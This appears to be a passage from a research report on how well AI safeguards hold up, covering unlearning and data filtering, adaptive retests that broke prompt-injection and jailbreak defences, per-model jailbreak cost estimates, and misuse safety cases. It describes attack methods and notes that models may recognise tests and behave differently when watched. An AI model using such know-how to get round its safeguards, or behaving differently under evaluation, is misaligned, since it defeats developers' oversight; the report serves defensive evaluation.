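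Dang and colleagues (2025) describe another drawback. Training ties words from the forget set to the disruptive signal, so a single one of those words in an otherwise ordinary question can make the model answer badly. For example, an unlearned model may respond with nonsense to a harmless question that mentions a virus. Adding random noise to the activations for retain text during training made the models less sensitive to such words, but did not address the concealment.

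### Dominant and minor components

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why relearning is so fast. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. In Llama-3.1-8B, a few dominant components account for most of the variation, and thousands of minor ones account for the rest. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Changes to the minor components were smaller, but relearning reversed a smaller share of them.

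From a simplified model of training, they derive how much of the change along component k relearning reverses:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−b·σ²·T)

Here σ² is the variance of the activations along that component, T is the number of relearning steps and b is a constant. If one component has a variance of 100, another has a variance of 1, and b·T is 0.03, relearning reverses 1 − e^(−3), or 95%, of the change along the first and 3% of the change along the second.

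If this account is right, unlearning should last longer when it acts on minor components. In Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), Xiao and colleagues therefore removed the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. They combined MCU with RMU and with a newer method, MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of certain layers to right angles with their original values. They also tried two existing techniques for making unlearning last. CIR filters dominant components out of the weight updates, and SAM looks for weights where small changes have little effect. The table gives accuracy on held-out facts after a relearning test like Deeb and Roger's, so lower is better.

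| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 54.6% | 49.8% | 64.3% |
| RMU + MCU | 53.9% | 48.7% | 54.9% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 28.5% | 31.4% | 36.9% |

MCU worked only in some cases. It made almost no difference on the two WMDP subjects when added to RMU alone, and in cybersecurity it lowered the MMLU score from 52.8% to 49.3%. It helped more when added to CIR, but SAM did better in cybersecurity. The results also depend on the settings. In biology, removing two components instead of eight left accuracy after relearning at 36.7%, worse than without MCU.

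The explanation behind the method has better support. When Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of random components instead of the dominant ones, cybersecurity accuracy after relearning was 37.6%, about the same as without MCU, so the choice of components matters. CIR, which made the largest difference in cybersecurity, also avoids dominant components, though in the weight updates. Even when an attacker had the original model and tried to copy its activations, cybersecurity accuracy reached only 28.7% with MCU.

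But these are the developers' own tests, and they are small. The biology set has 144 questions, of which about 29 were held out, so a difference of three percentage points there means little. The account of why unlearning fails is close to a tested mechanism. It gives much less assurance that the new method removes knowledge, since minor components might also recover under an untried attack.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of unlearning research through mid-2026, concludes that none of the families of methods it reviews makes a model equivalent to one never trained on the data. It adds that the standard benchmarks measure suppression well but can't certify removal.

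### Filtering the training data

A more direct way to keep information out of a model is to leave it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. Over 90% of documents pass the filter because they contain fewer than two words from a list. The stricter version discards all the others. In the other version, a small classifier reviews them in the last stage of training and lets the harmless ones back in.

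Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on general tests. When the filtered models had to judge each answer to a biological threat question without seeing the other options, they did no better than chance. Their multiple-choice scores were somewhat higher, and on those questions they were weaker than models trained with Circuit Breakers, the method that redirects harmful representations.

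When O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on text about the forbidden subject, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Retraining on unrelated encyclopedia articles, which quickly undid Circuit Breakers, had no effect on the filtered models. The earlier finding that harmless retraining weakens refusals therefore doesn't apply to knowledge that a model never had.

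Filtering training data comes close to guaranteeing that a model lacks a given fact, because a model can't recall what its training data neither stated nor implied. But this assumes the filter missed nothing, and no real filter is that good. A stricter filter also discards more useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of what it flags is about the target.

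An attacker could also afford to overcome the protection. The retraining took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and continuing for longer would cost little more. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to get. Creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. But they don't know how much effort an attacker would need to make an effective dataset.

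A finer filter can reduce the loss of useful text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. This removes more of the unwanted ability than document filtering does for the same loss of other abilities, and the advantage grows with model size. The method still selects tokens by subject, which only roughly indicates which ones teach a dangerous ability.

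Filtering also has to happen before pre-training, so it can't help with a model that already exists. By August 2025, several leading developers had said that they filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Outsiders can't tell from these statements whether the assumption behind the safeguard holds.

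### Training a fresh model on an unlearned one

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether a model's behaviour reveals what it has learned. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another, the oracle, on English only. Then they retrained the bilingual model until its outputs matched the oracle's on text in both languages. They also trained a model from random weights to match the same outputs.

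All three models now behaved almost identically. But when the researchers retrained them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model recovered the language quickly, while the fresh one learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The bilingual model had passed the strictest possible behavioural test, matching the answers of a model that had never seen Korean, but it still had most of what it needed to use the language.

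Distillation is training one model on another's outputs. Developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. Lee and colleagues propose unlearning a subject first and then distilling the result into a fresh model. The old weights may still contain the knowledge, but the fresh model is trained only on outputs, which no longer express it. The developer needs labels for less than 0.01% of the pre-training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

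Training a fresh model is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. With suppressed weights θ and random noise N, the damaged weights are

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where α sets how much of the old weights to replace and β the strength of the noise. With α at 0.6, each weight keeps 40% of its value and the rest is noise. The researchers then distilled the undamaged model's outputs into this damaged copy. The larger α was, the more slowly the model relearned the unwanted ability and the more computation the repair took. This is what one would expect if the old weights were hiding the knowledge. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the computation.

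These results come from experiments on languages and arithmetic in small models. On WMDP, with a model of 2 billion weights, the method slowed relearning but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods made a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suggest that they used too little text to repair the model, only 0.015% of the amount in its original training data. Distillation also can't fix poor unlearning. In the arithmetic experiments, RMU left the model with some ability to multiply and divide and badly damaged its addition and subtraction, and distilling that model gave a less robust result than distilling one unlearned with a better method.

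### Confining knowledge to removable parts

A third approach lets the model learn the unwanted subject, but only in a part that developers can later delete. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced this idea. In a model with 0.7 billion weights, the method directed the learning from 20 words related to virology into a small set of units. After those units were deleted and the model was retrained on virology text, its prediction error had risen by 0.182 on hazardous biology but only 0.032 on general text.

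Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking. Before training, they reserve a few units and attention heads in each layer for the subject. When the model trains on a text labelled as part of that subject, the algorithm updates only the reserved weights. When the text is clearly about something else, the algorithm switches off the reserved weights, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Texts with no clear label can update all the weights. At the end of training, the developers set the reserved weights to zero.

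Filtering fails when a dangerous document gets past the classifier, because the model learns from it like any other. With masking, such a document still tends to update mainly the reserved weights, because the model already relies mostly on them for that subject. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring which weights unlabelled examples updated most. They also found that less knowledge leaked into the other weights in larger models, although they tested this only in models with 8 to 64 million weights.

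To test the method on real text, they trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed biology. They then retrained it on biology until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all of Wikipedia.

| Method | Biology text needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million tokens |
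| Selective Gradient Masking | 92 million tokens |

The filtered models show how long a model takes to learn biology when it has read very little of it, a comparison that ordinary relearning tests lack. The RMU model needed about a seventh as much text as the model with the stricter filter, which again suggests that RMU hid the knowledge. The masked model needed as much text as the filtered one and knew more about neighbouring subjects, but it took about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

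Masking also has the clearest mechanism of the methods described here. The developers decide in advance which part of the model should hold the knowledge, check that it does, and delete that part. But a model with 254 million weights is too small to show how cleanly biology would separate from chemistry or medicine in a model a thousand times larger.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when someone provides it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats that were hard for non-experts but easy for anyone with the right scientific abstract. The filtered models did badly without the abstract and well with it. A model with web search could find such material by itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a user could too, so the model may add little. It could add more if the difficult part is combining many sources.

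Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model largely prevented it from using the abstracts. But no model tested, with either safeguard or both, withstood an attacker who retrained it and supplied the abstracts.

Filtering training data also seems to keep a model from learning particular facts, but not from being willing to produce harmful text. Other researchers removed toxic and harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs specific documents to learn a laboratory technique, but can produce insults or agree to a harmful request without having read any particular text. If so, removing knowledge can support a claim that a model doesn't know how to do something, but it can't replace refusal training for harms that require no special knowledge.

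## How often unexplained robustness failed, and what that cost

Researchers have several times attacked a group of published safeguards, tailoring each attack to the safeguard's design, and compared the results with what the developers first reported. These retests are the best evidence of how often unexplained robustness is real. The earliest ones tested safeguards for image classifiers, which are programs that name what a picture shows.

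### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

An attacker can make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. By 2017, researchers had proposed many defences, including detectors meant to recognise altered images. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested ten of these detectors. Two caught at least 98% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker did not know a detector was in use. When the attacker did know, every attack succeeded, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed without a detector. Five of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

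A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from a leading conference whose developers reported high robustness even against an attacker with full access to the classifier. They broke six completely and one in part. These seven had done well in earlier tests because they disrupted the gradient, which automated attacks use to work out how to change the image. The classifiers were still vulnerable, and attacks succeeded once the researchers found a way around the disruption.

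By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) retested thirteen recent defences and got past all of them. Most added no robustness, even though almost all had passed an adaptive test. Developers had often weakened these tests by reusing attacks that had broken earlier defences instead of adapting them to their own.

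### Language models

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences against prompt injection on agents built from two small models. With no defence, planted instructions worked on one agent in 56% of cases, and the best defence lowered this to 12%. After the researchers adapted the attacks, more than half succeeded against each defence they tried on either agent. One defence, a trained detector, had flagged 61% of the original attacks but flagged only 1% of the adapted ones on one agent and 10% on the other.

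Human testers have also exposed weaknesses that automated tests missed. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) examined four defences that developers had mostly tested with single messages. Experts using longer conversations got past the defences much more often than automated attacks did. They also recovered biosecurity knowledge from a model that had supposedly unlearned it.

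Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran the broadest retest for language models, covering twelve defences. Their study appeared in October 2025 and then at USENIX Security 2026, a major computer security conference.

The table below also includes two retests of single defences. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) attacked a defence that blocks prompts that strongly activate two directions in a model's activations, one for harmful content and one for jailbreaks. Narisetty and colleagues ran an adaptive test of Progent, the tool-call checker.

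| Retest | Safeguards | Earlier result | Held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 detectors of altered images | Some detected nearly all altered images | 0 |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 for image classifiers | High robustness to attackers with full access | 2, and 1 in part |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 for image classifiers | Robust, usually in an adaptive test | 0 |
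| Zhan and colleagues, 2025 | 8 against prompt injection | Static attack success as low as 12% on one agent and below 9% on the other | 0 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | 12 against jailbreaks or prompt injection | Attack success near zero for most | 0 |
| Derya and Sunar, 2026 | JBShield | Attack success of 0% in some settings | 0 (up to 53.4%) |
| Narisetty and colleagues, 2026 | Progent | Attack success cut from 39.9% to 1.0% | 1 (2.6%) |

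The rows should not be added together, because the studies overlap and use different standards. For example, the studies by Zhan and Nasr both include the same commercial detector and the technique of repeating the user's request after untrusted text. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to show that a defence was weaker than reported, while Zhan and colleagues aimed for a high success rate.

### Four families of defence

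The twelve defences belong to four families. Four are filters, and three train the model on examples of attacks. Three prompting defences add instructions or markers that remind the model of its real task. Two secret-knowledge defences rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know, such as a hidden key that the model must repeat after reading suspicious text.

All four families of defence failed in the retest. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from a reported 2% to 96%. The rate was 100% against both Circuit Breakers and StruQ, another trained defence, and 98% against RPO, which adds an automatically optimised instruction to the prompt. Data Sentinel, the defence with the hidden key, missed every attack, though it had reportedly missed almost none before.

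Nasr and colleagues published results for seven of the other defences on the same set of agent tasks, with and without each one. The table gives attack success rates and, in the last column, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

| Defence | Family | Static, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
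| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The static attacks never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the adaptive attack succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of cases. A developer who tested a new defence only on that model, and only with the static attacks, would have reported a perfect score even if the defence had no effect.

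Although all twelve defences failed, some gave partial protection. Spotlighting, which marks the parts of a text that the model should trust, made almost no difference on Gemini but lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues suspect that a larger attack budget would have raised the low rates on GPT-5 Mini. Some defences also slowed the attacker. On Gemini, the median number of queries before a first success rose from 13 without a defence to 46 with PIGuard.

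More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes by attacking some of the same defences. People succeeded in all 29 scenarios that they and the automated search both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But most individual attempts failed. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions worked without the MELON defence and 0.4% with it. Such a defence could be useful against casual attackers, even though a determined group will get past it.

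### What twelve failures in twelve can show

If the twelve defences were a random sample, we could apply the formula for a clean test run, counting defences instead of trials. At 95% confidence, the share of published defences that would survive an attack this strong would then be below 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or about 22%. One in five could still be sound, so this result is too weak to show that defences don't work.

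However, the sample was not random. Nasr and colleagues chose well-known defences that covered a range of techniques. They left out CaMeL and similar designs because these fix a plan in advance, which was bound to defeat the attacks in most of the scenarios they had selected. Athalye and colleagues also left out two defences with proofs. These choices made sense for studies of how to evaluate defences, but they excluded the safeguards with the best explanations.

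How researchers choose which defences to test can change what the count means. Imagine 100 published defences, of which 30 would survive a strong attack. A random sample of twelve would contain no survivors only about 1% of the time. But if researchers pick twelve in which they have already noticed a weakness, they may find no survivors every time. Publication adds to the problem, because a team that fails to break a defence has a less interesting paper to write. Nicholas Carlini also co-wrote four of the five group studies in the table, so they are not independent samples of attackers.

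Tramèr and colleagues did the most to limit this bias. They considered only defences accepted at three leading conferences, chose one for each main idea, and reported on every defence they initially selected. It is therefore harder to dismiss the thirteen failures they found as a selection of easy targets. Peer-reviewed defences may be better than average, in which case the survival rate among all published defences would be lower than in the study.

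The retests show that developers' original evaluations repeatedly reported failure rates near zero for safeguards that failed in most attempts when retested. The retests don't show how often safeguards fail in general.

### What held

The best-known survivor from the image studies is adversarial training, in the form developed by Madry and colleagues. During training, an algorithm searches for the most damaging change to each image, within a size limit, and trains the classifier on the result:

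minimise over θ: E[ max over δ of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ is the classifier's weights, x is an image, y is its correct label and δ is the change to the image. The inner maximisation is the attack, so at every training step the classifier faces an attack optimised against its current weights. When Athalye and colleagues attacked this classifier, it still labelled 47% of images correctly. They completely broke six other defences, reducing their accuracy to between 0% and 9%.

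Nasr and colleagues note that only adversarial training has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the attacks it covers. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), it is still robust in tests but scales poorly to large models, does not carry over to other kinds of attack, and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Some other defences come with a proof that no change to an image below a certain size can alter the model's answer, but that size is typically smaller than what a person would notice. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a successful attack on defences of this kind. Attacks on language models have no such size limit, so there is no clear set of attacks to train against.

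Leading language models have nevertheless become harder to attack. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li tested three of them in 21 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first message and 8.3% to 19.0% when the attacker could adapt over 15 rounds. The first-message results again greatly overstated the models' robustness, but even the adaptive rates are much lower than those in the study of twelve defences.

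Prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred, according to Anthropic figures quoted by Narisetty and colleagues. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed in about 99% of cases. The actual figure is lower, which suggests that some cases were much harder to attack than others. A developer who knew why might be able to make the other cases harder to attack too.

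### Rising effort and uneven protection

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 leading systems since November 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, in every system whose safeguards it tested. The jailbroken systems answered forbidden requests nearly as accurately as a similar model without safeguards.

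Jailbreaks now take longer to find in some systems. Experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model and over 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, in another released six months later. They used a publicly known weakness against the earlier model but had to develop a new attack for the later one. The comparison covers only two models and one of the most heavily defended subjects. The institute says the progress followed new layers of protection, such as OpenAI's deliberative alignment and Anthropic's classifiers. It does not isolate the effect of each layer, so the improvement is also unexplained.

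Progress was slower for other subjects, for some developers and for models with public weights. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public contest, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute concludes that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort developers put into them.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared four developers' models in July. The researchers, who work with the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques. They tried 1,000 random combinations on each model and 500 more guided by experts. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five subjects.

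| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-guided | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The costs are for random search with this toolkit. The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound based on a search that found nothing, so $14,000 would not necessarily buy a working attack. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every subject. But the technical report requires success in only one subject, and its expert-guided search found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

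Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adjust to a model's responses, so the zeros don't contradict the AI Security Institute's finding that its experts eventually got past every system. The results show that two developers have blocked a large set of easily available attacks and that two others have not.

### Whether explained safeguards did better

None of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had a tested mechanism or a guarantee by construction. By this report's classification, the four filters and RPO had only observations behind them, and the other seven defences had a rationale. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, for instance, rest on the reasonable idea that attacks work by distracting the model from its task, but Nasr and colleagues found that much the same kinds of attack worked with and without these defences. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless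 task in place of the user's request, and treats any tool call that appears in both runs as a sign of planted instructions. Its developers called it "provable" in the title of their paper, but it worked only if attackers did not exploit the difference between the two runs. Attackers who knew the design reached a 95% success rate on one model.

JBShield had a more detailed explanation, since its developers had found two relevant directions inside the model, but attacks still succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five settings. The directions described the jailbreaks the developers had collected. Nobody had shown that a prompt must activate both directions to produce a harmful answer, and Derya and Sunar found prompts that activated only one and still worked. JBShield's rationale was therefore based on evidence from inside the model, which is weaker than a tested mechanism for the whole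 safeguard.

Derya and Sunar's replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification, uses the refusal direction, which researchers had already tested by intervention. It measures that direction at several layers and token positions and flags unusual patterns. To get an answer, an attacker has to weaken the refusal signal while keeping the pattern looking normal, and these aims conflict. When the attacker had full knowledge of the defence, the best attack Derya and Sunar tried succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. This is promising, but they designed both the defence and the attack.

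*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison between defences with and without guarantees by construction. The researchers hid three secrets in a model's instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them, learning from each round of ten attempts. Five common defences that relied on a language model to recognise or resist the attack failed after between 39 and 277 rounds, though none had failed completely in the first 25. A simple program that blocked any answer containing text from the instructions let nothing through in 15,000 attacks.

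That result is partly circular because the researchers detected leaks by searching for the same kind of exact text that the filter blocked. The filter does guarantee that the exact text won't get out, but neither it nor the search would have detected a secret that was translated or written in code. Most of the researchers also work for a company that sells security testing.

| Grade | Safeguard | Result in the stronger test |
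|---|---|---|
| Observation | Four filters and RPO | All failed in most attempts on at least one model |
| Rationale | Seven others in the twelve-defence study | All failed in most attempts on at least one model |
| Rationale | Adversarial training for images | Held in part |
| Rationale with internal evidence | JBShield | Failed in up to 53.4% of attempts |
| Partly tested mechanism | Representation Trajectory Verification | Failed in 7% of attempts |
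| Guarantee by construction, if the rules are right | Progent | Failed in 2.6% of attempts |
| Guarantee by construction, for exact text only | Output filter with fixed rules | No failures in 15,000 attacks |

The better-explained safeguards did better, but there are only three of them. The researchers who tested two of them had an interest in the outcome, and Progent was tested against only one handwritten attack, on a small model. Adversarial training doesn't fit this pattern, because it has held up for years with only a rationale behind it.

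The value of an explanation would be hard to isolate even in a much larger comparison, because safeguards with guarantees tend to have narrow aims, such as stopping one kind of tool call, which are easier both to achieve and to explain. A fair test would compare explained and unexplained safeguards with the same aim, under attacks of the same strength.

### Decisions based on wrong figures

A wrong robustness figure can lead people to make a system less safe. Some developers of image defences combined their method with adversarial training and reported that the two worked better together. Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, so anyone who trusted the published tests and added one of those defences to adversarial training would have weakened their model.

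Companies' documents can mislead in the same way. Nasr and colleagues include xAI's model card for Grok 4 among the evaluations that reuse fixed sets of known attacks. Such results show how a model handles known attacks, but customers may take them as a measure of how it will handle new ones.

### Retesting after every change

When nobody knows what a safeguard depends on, any change to the model could weaken it. With expert guidance, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in its successor, Grok 4.5. In the four other subjects, they found at least as many in the newer model as in the older one. Someone who retested only biology would have concluded that the safeguards had improved.

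Changing one setting can affect robustness as much as changing the model. Cisco's *proprietary problems* reports that turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of multi-message attacks by about 45 percentage points. Results also depend on the type of test. GPT-5.4 failed in 2.74% of single-message attacks and 24.68% of multi-message ones, while Amazon's Nova Lite did much better in the multi-message test. Without an explanation for a model's robustness, a developer has to repeat both kinds of test for every model and important setting.

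### Repairs that cover only known attacks

MetaSecAlign is Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with extra training against prompt injection, so comparing the two models shows what that training achieved. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, it lowered the success rate of static attacks from 35% to 5%, but that of adaptive attacks only from 100% to 96%. It did slow attackers down, raising the median number of queries before a first success from 14 to 37.

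Developers of commercial models face the same problem when they block attacks that circulate online. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly because companies patch them, so they wrote new versions that kept the underlying ideas. With expert guidance, 77% of the resulting combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. A developer who knew why the original attack worked could try to fix the cause, which might stop the new versions too.

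### Over-refusal and lost work

Developers can compensate for a filter's blind spots by making it block more, but this makes the agent less useful to ordinary users. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its tasks without a defence and only 39% with either Protect AI or PIGuard. With Protect AI, adaptive attacks still succeeded 90% of the time. A company using that filter would have lost almost half of the agent's useful work in exchange for very little protection against a capable attacker.

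Similarly, two of the image detectors that Carlini and Wagner examined had to flag 40% of normal colour photographs to catch 70% of altered ones, even when the attacker didn't know about the detectors. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that open language models with strong safety training often resisted attacks but also refused more requests or failed without giving an answer.

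CaMeL's robustness can be explained, but it too completes fewer tasks than an undefended agent. However, its developers can identify the rule that blocked a task and decide whether to keep it, whereas a developer whose trained filter blocks a harmless request may only be able to adjust the filter's threshold or retrain it.

### Uneven protection between developers

An attacker refused by one model can try another, so the weakest widely available model limits how much the others' safeguards achieve. In FAR.AI's comparison, an attacker who found no working attack on Claude Fable 5 could expect to find one on Grok 4.5 for $58, or for $24 in cybersecurity.

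The AI Security Institute attributes most of the difference to effort, and FAR.AI points out that the methods needed to fix the weaknesses it found are already public, so missing explanations are probably not the main cause. But developers' published figures make the gap hard to see, because they usually compare a new model with the same company's previous one on the company's own tests. A model can improve with every release and still be far behind its competitors. Scores for whole systems also do not show which layer stopped an attack, which a developer with a limited budget would need to know to decide which methods to copy first.

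## What explanation a safety case should require

In a safety case, a developer has to show how its test results support a decision. The top claim might be that a shop's AI assistant will not disclose one customer's address to another. The developer breaks this into smaller claims and argues that together they are enough to establish it. The smaller claims might be that testers failed to extract any address, that they were at least as skilled as likely attackers, and that customers will use the version the testers attacked. Each lowest-level claim needs evidence, such as a test record or the testers' qualifications.

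Once the reasoning is written down, a critic can challenge one step and see what else depends on it. But all three claims about the assistant could be true even if nobody knew why it keeps addresses private. A developer can therefore build a safety case, sometimes quite a good one, without explaining how any safeguard works.

### A misuse case without a mechanism

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote a safety case for a hypothetical developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The safeguards include refusal training, filters, identity checks, account bans and rewards for reporting jailbreaks. The top claim is that, with these safeguards, the model does not add more than a stated amount of expected harm.

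The developer first measures how much work it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team (people paid to attack the system) tries to get them answered. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent. Real bans would interrupt the test, so red-teamers are told when they would have lost their account instead of being banned. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and the developer adds that to the time spent.

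An "uplift model" then turns the extra time into an estimate of added risk. Suppose novices make a attempts per year and each success causes damage D. If p(t) is the probability of success for someone who invests time t, and f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to invest, the expected harm per year is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and again for a world with it. The difference is the uplift. Safeguards reduce it by using up the attacker's time. If a novice makes Q requests per day and needs E(r) extra days to get r of them past the safeguards, then

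p_with safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without safeguards(r/Q)

As an invented example, suppose novices make ten attempts a year and each success would cause $1 billion in damage. Half of the novices spend 30 days on an attempt and half spend 90. Without safeguards, they make one request a day. Evading the safeguards adds two days to each request, so a novice gets as far in 90 days with safeguards as in 30 days without them.

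| Situation | Success after 30 days | Success after 90 days | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 1% | $55 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.2% | 2% | $110 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | 10% | $600 million |

The assistant adds $545 million of expected harm per year without safeguards and $55 million with them. If the developer's limit is $100 million, it may release the assistant only with the safeguards.

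Safeguards can also fail after release. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that appears suddenly and permanently defeats the safeguards. Harm rises after a delay, because novices still need weeks or months to finish an attempt. With the values they chose, the risk took three months to cross the limit. The developer in their example promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month of identifying such a danger, so it has up to two months to notice it.

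### The premises that replace an explanation

None of the claims in this case is about why a safeguard works. The case allows for safeguards that skilled attackers can break. This is realistic, since the UK's AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested. The developer has to notice a successful attack in time rather than predict every future attack.

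Much therefore depends on the red team. Its members must be more capable than typical novices, have at least the same resources and be paid well for succeeding. They must also keep searching for jailbreaks after release, including on social media and black markets, because many more people can then look for weaknesses. If a group finds a jailbreak and keeps it secret, the developer may not start fixing it in time.

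The harm also has to develop slowly, and the developer has to be able to revoke access. Clymer and colleagues leave fast-developing threats as an open problem, and say this kind of case is hard to make when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm. Restricting access is the developer's last resort, and it no longer works once the weights are public.

Another premise is that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Clymer and colleagues support it partly by arguing that models could not fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. That was reasonable in May 2025, but the argument is weaker now that models often recognise tests. More behavioural tests cannot fully settle this, because the model might recognise those too. Evidence from inside the model would help most with this premise, even though the case as written does not require it.

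An explanation would also make the promise of a repair more credible, since blocking only the reported attack may not stop variations of it.

The rest of the argument depends mostly on experts, who judge whether the requests are representative, how many people would attempt an attack and whether the model's assumptions are cautious enough. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also warn against making every estimate as cautious as possible, because repeated false alarms would burden developers for no benefit.

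### What developers do in practice

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains one of the most detailed public arguments of this kind. The argument covers misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and has eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The third is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Its four supporting claims rest on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training these models received, and Anthropic's assessment of the models' alignment. Anthropic also lists ways the argument could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

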